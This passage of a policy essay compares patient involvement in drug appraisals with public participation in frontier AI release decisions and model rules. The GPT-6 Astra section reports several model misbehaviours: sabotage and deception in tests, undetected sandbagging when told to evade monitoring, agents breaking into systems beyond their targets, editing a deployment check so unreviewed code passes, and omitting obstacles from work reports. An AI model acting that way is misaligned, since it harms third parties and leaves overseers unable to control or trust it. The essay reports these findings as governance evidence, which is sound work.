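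Hashem and colleagues avoided some of these problems by watching meetings as well as doing 41 interviews. Two patient experts said they had felt unnecessary, and one described having to interrupt to make her point. Several committee members distrusted patient experts because drug companies gave money to patient groups. But another patient expert, who was young, confident and knowledgeable, impressed her committee. In one appraisal, the chair argued for a more flexible approach to a doubtful quality-of-life model because the patient expert had made a compelling case.

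The chair's intervention is the kind of influence that is hard to detect with the other methods, because it happened during the discussion, concerned a technical assumption, and might have left no trace in the guidance. Few researchers can repeat this work, since they need NICE's permission to attend the closed sessions. Three drugs are also too few to show how often such influence occurs.

### Collecting cases and defining impact

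A collection of cases can describe influence in more detail than a survey can. Lopez Gousset, Silveira Silva and colleagues (2024), in *The three-domain impact framework for characterizing impact of patient involvement*, gathered 24 first-hand accounts between 2019 and 2021. Twelve came from patients or their representatives and most of the others from people working in or for HTA bodies. The researchers grouped the effects that people reported into three domains:

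- The basis of the recommendation, including the evidence, the committee's interpretation of it and the recommendation itself.
- The HTA body, for example if staff become more aware of patients' needs or improve their procedures.
- The patients who took part, who may feel heard or learn how the system works.

Patient input most often affected how data were interpreted, as described in 19 of the 24 accounts. Eleven described patients bringing new data, such as a survey on whether people would travel for a treatment. Ten described a direct effect on the recommendation. In one, an agency dropped a plan to withdraw funding after patients took part. In another, patients' evidence that they could live almost normally on a treatment helped win an appeal.

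The accounts show that patients sometimes change recommendations, but ten out of 24 doesn't measure how often. Lopez Gousset and colleagues recruited people through a professional network devoted to patient involvement, and someone with a striking story is more likely to send it in. Four contributors saw no clear impact. One patient representative wondered what would have happened if her group had stayed away: "would it have made any difference to the appraisal outcome?"

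The framework is useful because it separates different kinds of effect. Without it, an agency could report that patient involvement had "impact" when it had only trained the agency's staff or pleased the participants. Effects in the second and third domains are worth having, and one contributor said that attending a hearing had changed how she felt about the decision-making process. But these effects could all occur at a hearing held after the committee had decided, so only the first domain bears on whether the input was more than ceremonial.

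NICE has since drawn up its own definition of impact. Rasburn explains in *WHERE CAN PATIENTS HAVE AN IMPACT* that people who contributed to NICE's work felt valued and heard, but that it could be unclear how they had influenced decisions. NICE had no single definition of impact, so staff could not measure it consistently. It used a literature review, HTA methods and a focus group to draft 21 statements about where in the process patients could make a difference, each with an example.

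NICE then consulted on the draft and received 104 responses. More than 75 per cent of respondents agreed with 19 of the statements, and 63 and 71 per cent agreed with the other two. Their main complaint was that the examples needed to be clearer and more closely tied to how NICE develops guidance. Of the respondents whose roles Rasburn lists, 77 were NICE staff or committee members and only 20 were patients or their representatives. The agreement therefore came mostly from people whose own conduct the definition would help to assess. NICE published the final version in April 2026.

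A shared definition could supply the missing denominator. If staff recorded the same items in every appraisal, NICE could report how often patients affected, for example, the choice of outcomes, instead of relying on memorable cases. But a list of places where patients can have an impact still leaves someone to judge whether they had one in a particular appraisal. That judgement will be more convincing if the committee writes down its provisional view before it considers the patient evidence and notes afterwards what has changed. This would add a little work to each meeting. It would also put some pressure on members to find a change, so an agency would need to treat "nothing changed" as a respectable answer.

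Agencies could also explain what they rejected. The *EUPATI Guidance for Patient Involvement in Medicines Research and Development*, from a European programme that trains patients to take part in drug development, recommends that HTA bodies summarise patients' input and state how they used it. It also says they should give written reasons for leaving out a patient's suggestion. Under that rule, NICE would have told patients why its final documents left out their points about mental health and family costs.

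### Where patient input makes a difference

The most convincing example of patients changing a committee's mind concerns insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin for diabetes. One of the nine NICE committee members interviewed for *It's not evidence, it's insight* (Staley and Doherty, 2016) described the case. Trials had found that glargine and conventional insulin had the same effect on HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar control, but glargine cost much more, so there was little reason to pay for it based on those figures.

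Patients then told the committee that conventional insulin could make their blood sugar fall dangerously low at night. Some were so afraid of not waking up that they skipped doses, which left their blood sugar too high. The committee asked for a survey of how common this was and an estimate of how the higher blood sugar would affect survival. The results convinced it that some patients would do better on glargine.

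The story depends on one member's memory, but its sequence of events makes it more credible than a general statement that patients were helpful. The patients supplied a fact about behaviour that the trials had missed, which led the committee to commission research. All but one of Staley and Doherty's interviewees worried that patients' accounts were not robust evidence, and one feared that a sick person would sway the committee through sympathy. Staley and Doherty reply that the accounts are not meant to be research evidence, but are valuable because they make members look at the existing evidence differently. In the glargine case, the committee accommodated both views by taking the patients' account seriously enough to question the trial results, then testing it before relying on it.

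More often, patients help a committee understand what a result means. One member told Staley and Doherty about a treatment that improved people's scores on an eye chart. Patients explained that the improvement let them drive again and so return to work. Another member remembered a patient who had stopped taking a drug for a couple of days because the diarrhoea it caused would have kept her from the meeting. The manufacturer had listed the same side effect as a percentage. In NICE's questionnaires, too, patient input most often helped members interpret other evidence.

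Patients can also point out that a trial measured the wrong thing. In an appraisal of a psoriasis treatment, the trials had measured how much of the skin was affected, but patients said it mattered more whether the psoriasis was visible or on their joints. They can also describe effects that an economic model leaves out, such as a carer being able to sleep through the night. In the later of NICE's appraisals of treatments for ultra-rare diseases, more than a third of the committee members who answered said patients had helped clarify the data behind the QALY calculations.

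Patient input rarely seems to reverse a decision completely. Tran Minh and colleagues interviewed seven Finnish officials, and several could not recall a case where it had. They said it could support a decision or add to what doctors had told them, and that it was most useful for rare diseases and for drugs with little research behind them. They found little use for submissions that only asked for a drug or repeated published findings.

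Patients probably have more room to influence a decision when the other evidence leaves it open. In one of the appraisals that Hashem and colleagues followed, the drug was far too expensive, and the committee refused it after two meetings with little involvement from patients. In the other two, the cost per QALY was uncertain, and patients seemed to have more room to affect the result. Gentilini and Rana did not find conclusive evidence of this pattern. In the appraisal of elosulfase alfa, the committee was disappointed by the company's analyses, but it credited a close to average share of the patients' themes. However, Gentilini and Rana's study counted mentions, and nearly all the drugs in their sample had weak evidence, which left few well-supported drugs for comparison.

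Patients' influence also depends on when they take part. By the time an HTA committee meets, the trials are usually over. If the trials left out an outcome that patients care about, the committee can note the gap or ask for a survey, but it can no longer measure that outcome in the trial participants. The patients who advise the European Medicines Agency comment on the outcomes and the choice of participants while the company can still change both.

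## Finding where a frontier AI release is decided and whom it affects

There may be a stage at which outsiders can still influence the decision to release an AI model. Finding it means working out who makes that decision and when.

### From internal tests to staged access

A developer tests its model under its safety framework for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. Outside evaluators, including government institutes, may run their own tests before the company's leaders decide on the release. The company then often gives people access in stages.

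Public release comes late in this process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model. A model that can attack computers may do harm during the first two stages, before outsiders know it exists.

Outsiders who want to influence a release need to know who decides, but companies' safety frameworks are often vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it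 was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and some frameworks have changed since.

The US government has asked for comments on how developers should make these decisions, though not on a particular release. In *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance*, the Harvard-based GETTING-Plurality Research Network objected that a federal draft on preventing misuse of AI models left too much to developers' own views of acceptable risk, since commercial pressure would lead many of them to underrate the danger. The network wanted developers to publish their release criteria well in advance, including "tripwires" that would block or reverse a release. Outsiders could then at least check whether a company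 had followed its own rules.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is unusually well documented. OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

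On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and said it would have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test the model.

The public therefore heard about the danger almost four weeks before the release. This notice was useful, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But in the announcement, OpenAI did not ask for comments or say when it would decide, and it gave outsiders little evidence to assess. It also chose which safety organisations to involve.

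OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes outside testing, including tests for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

| Outside tester | What it examined | One result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Whether Astra would attack forbidden targets in simulated cyber exercises | It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out |
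| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task |
| Irregular, a security company | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for an earlier model |
| SecureBio, a non-profit organisation | Biological knowledge and safeguards | With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused |
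| Four private red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks | They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

In the UK institute's simulations, Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. It often suspected that the exercise was simulated, so the institute could not tell whether Astra would do the same in reality. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, warned that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often remarked that it was being tested.

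OpenAI listened to these testers in a meaningful sense. They had access that ordinary users don't get, and OpenAI published findings that were awkward for it. But they had no vote on the release, and the UK institute had no legal power to stop it. Their work was also technical. They could estimate how often a safeguard would fail, but that estimate doesn't determine how many failures would be acceptable in return for the model's benefits.

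OpenAI consulted other specialists about biological risks. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional thresholds for new tests, and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop. These people knew far more about viruses than a random group of citizens would, but they had no special authority to say what risks the rest of the population should accept.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI would not say when the model would become broadly available. OpenAI began the rollout and published the system card on 3 September, so outsiders could read the main evidence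 only after the company had announced its conclusion.

OpenAI's staff compiled a confidential report on the safeguards, which informed a recommendation by the company's Safety Advisory Group and then a decision by its leadership. The system card summarises the report publicly but leaves out details an attacker could use. Withholding those details is sensible, and a public review would have to withhold some too. But OpenAI revised the card after the release. On 9 September it added to its account of the limits of its tests of the model's behaviour, and on 22 September it corrected results on health questions because the earlier tests had been misconfigured. Consulting on a draft, as NICE does before it refuses a drug, might have revealed such problems earlier.

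The release also involved a trade-off that tests could not settle. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI conceded that this had become harder with Astra. When instructed to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection. OpenAI released it anyway because it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That may well have been the right call, but it is the kind of question people are asked in preference studies, and here OpenAI answered it on everyone's behalf. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said openly that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (quoted in Austin, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, 2026).

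OpenAI opened access to the most dangerous features in stages. A small group of testers could first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access to follow for vetted organisations and individuals who defend computer systems. Staging gives a company time to learn from early users before it widens access, but those users are people who applied and passed its checks.

### A decision not to release

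In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

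This shows that a developer's leaders can refuse a release even when they lose something by it. It also shows how little outsiders learn from a refusal, since OpenAI gave only a brief explanation. Customers who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra had no appeal process like NICE's.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it also reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it was the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the High level for helping to improve AI systems. When reporting on its work, it left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at reporting obstacles, or OpenAI may have decided that the fault mattered less than it had thought. People with a right to be told the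 reasons for the release could have asked OpenAI which explanation was correct.

Independent critics read system cards closely. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the High level, but doubted that the company's extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most. People were already using the model, so his criticism came too late to affect its release, though it might influence the next one.

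### Who has power over a release

The table lists the bodies with legal or practical power over a release in late 2026. The entries for the three US states describe laws enacted by the end of 2025. States often revise such laws, so anyone relying on one should check for later changes.

| Body | Power over a release | The public's rights before release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Decides whether, when and to whom to release a model | None, though it may consult anyone it likes |
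| European Commission | Can demand information, test a model, fine its developer, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, but does not approve models in advance | No right to see the developer's file or be heard |
| US federal bodies | A federal centre tests models by agreement with developers; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate harm to consumers; neither licenses models | None on a particular release |
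| California | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; fines of up to $1 million per violation | To read what developers publish; people may also report serious safety incidents to the state |
| New York | From January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | To read what developers publish |
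| Illinois | Regulates some uses of AI; employers must tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring | No say in a release; notice goes to workers when an employer uses AI |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by AI companies to regulate themselves | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Would coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents | None in the reported plans |

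The European Commission comes closest to the role of a drug regulator. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires developers to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then ask questions and, in a serious case, force a model off the market. But developers don't need its approval before putting a model on sale.

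California's law works mainly through publicity. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. For example, a company whose framework promises only to "consider" a pause has arguably complied if it considers one and then carries on.

In Washington, the pressure has mostly been for faster development. Austin recounts that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. On 29 September 2026 the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary but supposedly "morally binding". The next morning the FTC's chairman revealed that the agency was already investigating several signatories. Days later Trump appointed him to a new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relations with the same companies.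 Federal officials clearly have practical influence over releases, but they have exercised it through private meetings and threats, which give the public no chance to take part.

The companies have also been planning their own regulator. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the work on 15 September. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they went ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

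Austin objects that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, while nobody would supervise the new authority. Her article is an opinion piece, but the objection is strong. Shared tests could still improve safety, especially if they stopped companies from competing to test less. But the public would have standing only if its rules granted it, and the authority's founders would write those rules.

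Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But people who agree with a general call for safety often disagree about what to give up for it, and answering a poll doesn't give anyone standing in the decision.

### The people a release affects

The people a drug is meant for are fairly easy to identify, because patients usually know which disease they have and the label lists whom the drug is for. Frontier models have so many uses that they could affect almost anyone, though in quite different ways.

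Users are the easiest to identify, and they have some influence because they can stop paying. They benefit from a better model, but they are also harmed when it goes wrong. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to deploy unreviewed code. The deployment script blocked the code, so Astra changed the script to allow an exception. Such cases were rare, with OpenAI's monitor flagging 34 serious actions in 54,218 simulated tasks, fewer than half as many as for the earlier model. Some users are teenagers, and OpenAI separately tests how its models respond to them on subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm.

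Users also disagree with each other. Tighter restrictions on GPT-6.2 made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, and OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions hindered some legitimate research. A security researcher might reasonably want fewer restrictions so that she can find flaws before criminals do, while a small hospital that takes months to install updates might want more.

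Other people are harmed by what users do with a model. When OpenAI assessed the cyber risks of Astra, it considered attacks that spread by themselves through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to financial systems that caused billions of dollars in losses. The victims would include people who depend on the electricity supply or have money in a bank. OpenAI considered their interests when it designed the safeguards, but without asking them. They can't easily send a representative, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. The NHS patients who lose care when NICE approves an expensive drug have the same problem.

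Workers may be affected when employers use a model to change or eliminate their jobs. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra for work such as building financial models, which matters to a junior analyst, but the thresholds that govern a release concern catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Even if OpenAI had invited her to comment on the safety tests, her main concern, her job, would not have affected whether the model passed. She would need a say in what the tests covered, much as patient groups have a say in NICE's scope.

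The owners of computer systems can be affected even when no one intends to harm them. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) went beyond their assigned targets and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, and no customer had asked for the attack.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which people rely on whether or not they have ever used ChatGPT. If OpenAI had asked all its customers about the risks of its agents, it would have reached Medicare patients only by chance. The laws in California and New York would not have given those patients a part in the release decision either, because the patients live in Australia.

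System owners do sometimes hear from a developer before a release. When Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI reported them to the organisations that maintain the software. Irregular did the same with the flaws Astra found during Irregular's tests, including one that let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database. These reports are valuable, and may matter more to the organisations that receive them than a seat at a meeting. But they concern particular flaws, and they let an organisation repair its software without giving it any say in when the model is released.

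### No approval, no hearing

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer in most places doesn't need a public body's permission to release its product. This structural difference matters more for public participation than any detail of procedure, because patients gained their rights within reviews that already existed. Without a review, the public has no draft to comment on, no committee to address and no official decision to appeal.

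A company could grant all of these rights voluntarily, as it would under proposals for public panels, but it could also withdraw them. Patients have had a similar problem even with a public agency, as when the FDA cancelled its 2025 meeting on deramiocel. The public would have even less protection if a company cancelled a hearing it was never required to hold.

There are serious arguments against making developers wait for approval. Only 75 days separated the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI had abandoned another version in between. A model could easily be replaced before a review as thorough as a NICE appraisal was finished. Delay can also harm people, as families argued in the eteplirsen case. Software defenders who wait for a better model may leave flaws open that an attacker finds by other means. Testing before release also has limits. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила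 сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December that a model may pass its safety tests and still behave differently in use.

These are good reasons not to copy drug approval in every detail, but weaker reasons to exclude the public, because some decisions can carry over from one model to the next. For example, the level of risk a company will accept could stay the same for several releases, which would leave time to consult people about it.

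The courts don't fill this gap either. People may be able to sue over harm caused by a model, but they generally have to wait until it happens and then show who caused it. A hospital manager worried about Astra could have written to OpenAI or to a newspaper between 7 August and 3 September. OpenAI might have taken her letter seriously, but it had no duty to reply.

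## Collecting public input on the rules for models

Long before a model is ready, its developer must decide how it should behave, such as when to refuse a request or how to discuss politics. Anthropic writes these rules in what it calls a constitution, and OpenAI in its Model Spec. The public can comment on such documents without waiting for a release.

Public input on the rules for models is the easiest kind to organise. The hospital manager worried about Astra would have needed test results to judge its safeguards, but she could say at any time whether a chatbot should discuss a patient's medication with someone who claims to be a nurse. The rules are in ordinary language, and discussing them reveals nothing useful to an attacker. They can also carry over from one model to the next, so a new release doesn't make a consultation out of date. A developer gives up little by agreeing to a consultation,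 because it doesn't delay a release.

Even so, developers have mostly written the rules themselves. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, complains that a few private firms are setting the rules for American life without citizens' input. The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, says that a handful of employees shape these systems through an opaque internal process. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with asking the public for input.

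### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, to train a language model on principles collected from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believed this was the first language model trained that way.

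A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools did not track. The researchers also screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. At the time only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

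Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. The moderators counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing the constitution could not give the model a way to report anything. The consultation could use only requests that fitted the training method, which excluded some that people might reasonably make.

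The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical participant voted on roughly one in seven of the surviving statements. Software then looked for people who had voted alike and found two groups. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than its 1,002 participants. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the level of agreement in the two groups:

Consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

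A hypothetical statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72. One with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 40 per cent in the smaller scores only 0.38, although about three quarters of all participants agree with it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so both hypothetical statements would have missed it.

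*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this, because the larger group can't impose a statement that the smaller one rejects. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. Blind people, for example, might be scattered across both groups, and their shared objection to a statement would hardly affect its score.

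Most statements did not divide participants much. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. But this is weak evidence of consensus on how a model should behave, because participants judged each statement separately. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind. The researchers didn't ask what it should do when it can't be both, and left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

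The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

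Then the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. In this kind of training, a model judges which of two responses better fits a principle, and further training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model, 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

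Human raters found no significant difference in how helpful the models were. The models' scores for harm differed slightly, but the paper labels this measure "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is hard to tell which model was less harmful.

The models date from 2023, and their scores are now only of historical interest. But the experiment showed that a developer could turn ordinary people's statements into training instructions without making a model noticeably less capable. It didn't show that the model followed those instructions, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle.

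Anthropic suggested that members of the public had "collectively directed" a model's behaviour, perhaps for the first time. That description is generous, because the researchers supplied the first examples, decided which statements were relevant and set the cut-off. But they published the data and their code, so a critic can check which statements a different cut-off would have included.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

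OpenAI began by paying other people to develop methods for collecting public input. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each and received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose the teams. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the teams learned.

The Collective Dialogues team held discussions with Americans and produced guidelines for AI assistants, including one on vaccine information. Each guideline had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans. But in each session, a small group thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the others said, and the majority outvoted them.

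Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer can't rely on a single survey. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which also made them more enthusiastic about how models behaved. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech-recognition software performed poorly on Tagalog and other local languages.

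The grants produced methods for gathering opinions, and OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to apply such methods to its own models. The version of the Model Spec released with OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) included some changes based on pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller exercise that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and gave reasons.

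The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of a document that is vague in places, not approval of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, which could make the agreement look closer than it was.

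Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. An AI model looked for patterns and drafted new wording in one, and a researcher did so in the other. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

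OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks that the survey had not covered. Two vendors' summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give matching accounts of three decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
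| State that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could enable the targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and work on safeguards |

OpenAI already intended to allow erotica eventually, and it refused the only one of the three proposals that would have changed its plans. The refusal was defensible, because someone who ranks four answers to a single request for a campaign message has no reason to think about what happens when a party sends a million such messages. But a better consultation would tell participants about the wider risk before they answer. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant,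 and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate.

OpenAI later released much of what the participants had told it. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for judging responses to 986 prompts. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. One criterion was that the response should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. Both received positive average ratings. A shorter version of the dataset keeps no more than four compatible criteria for each prompt and includes neither of these two. Hitzig and colleagues admit that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

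They also tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences between new responses. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A summary of a group's preferences is therefore a fairly weak guide to those of any one member. The criteria come with a notice that they represent the participants and not OpenAI, so publishing them did not commit the company to following them.

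### Public input in the current documents

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes many changes in the company's rules for its models to public feedback, which it gathered through online forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version without public involvement. OpenAI has also released a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec, which makes it easier to check whether an adopted rule has any effect.

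Anthropic's record is more limited. In 2024 it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from the collective experiment, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long essay on Claude's character and values, which makes it hard to trace any line to public input. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on the essay, but did not report a public consultation. Frazier (2026) states in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped the essay.

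*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) observes that many early efforts to gather public input on AI were seen as "nice to have" and easy to keep separate from core governance. Rose used to work at Meta, which ran public deliberations with Stanford University that have since grown into a joint programme with other companies. He is more hopeful about the future because he thinks public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk that companies can't ignore.

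### The EU's code of practice

The European Union opened up the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their legal duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. Nearly 1,000 people joined the first meeting, which the European Commission's AI Office held online on 30 September 2024. They came from AI developers, other businesses, universities, copyright holders' groups and civil society. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Participants could comment in writing on three drafts before the final code appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

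Developers had better access than everyone else. They could attend the general meetings, and the chairs also met them in separate workshops during each round of drafting. The AI Act also treats the two groups differently, since the AI Office may invite developers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations "may support the process".

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this arrangement gave the largest AI companies a structural advantage. They said other participants were often limited to posting short questions in an online tool and voting for the ones they wanted answered. Before the drafting began, the Commission had explained that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and had promised to share the minutes of their workshops with all participants.

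This reply has some merit, because the chairs needed to know which requirements developers could actually meet. But minutes are a poor substitute for attending, because a civil society group that reads afterwards that a company called a test impractical can't ask the company why.

Civil society groups also objected to the content of the third draft, which made it optional for developers to consider large-scale discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. Defenders of the change pointed out that the Act's safety duties concern risks specific to the most capable models, and that other laws deal with discrimination. The final code partly reversed the change. It requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for possible risks, but names only four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful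 manipulation.

The drafting also left some developers unhappy. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it went well beyond the Act. So privileged access did not give every company what it wanted. It may still have affected the code, but nobody outside the workshops knows what the drafts would have looked like without them.

### A citizens' council for model constitutions

Participants in all these exercises gave advice but did not make the final decision. Frazier, a legal scholar, proposes letting citizens decide through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The council would choose three model constitutions from a pool of candidates, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three.

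Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures, not from council members. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests models, would analyse the candidates and evaluate models trained on them. The chosen constitutions would normally stay in force for two years, but CAISI could recall the council to consider amendments if models changed too much before then. The next council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

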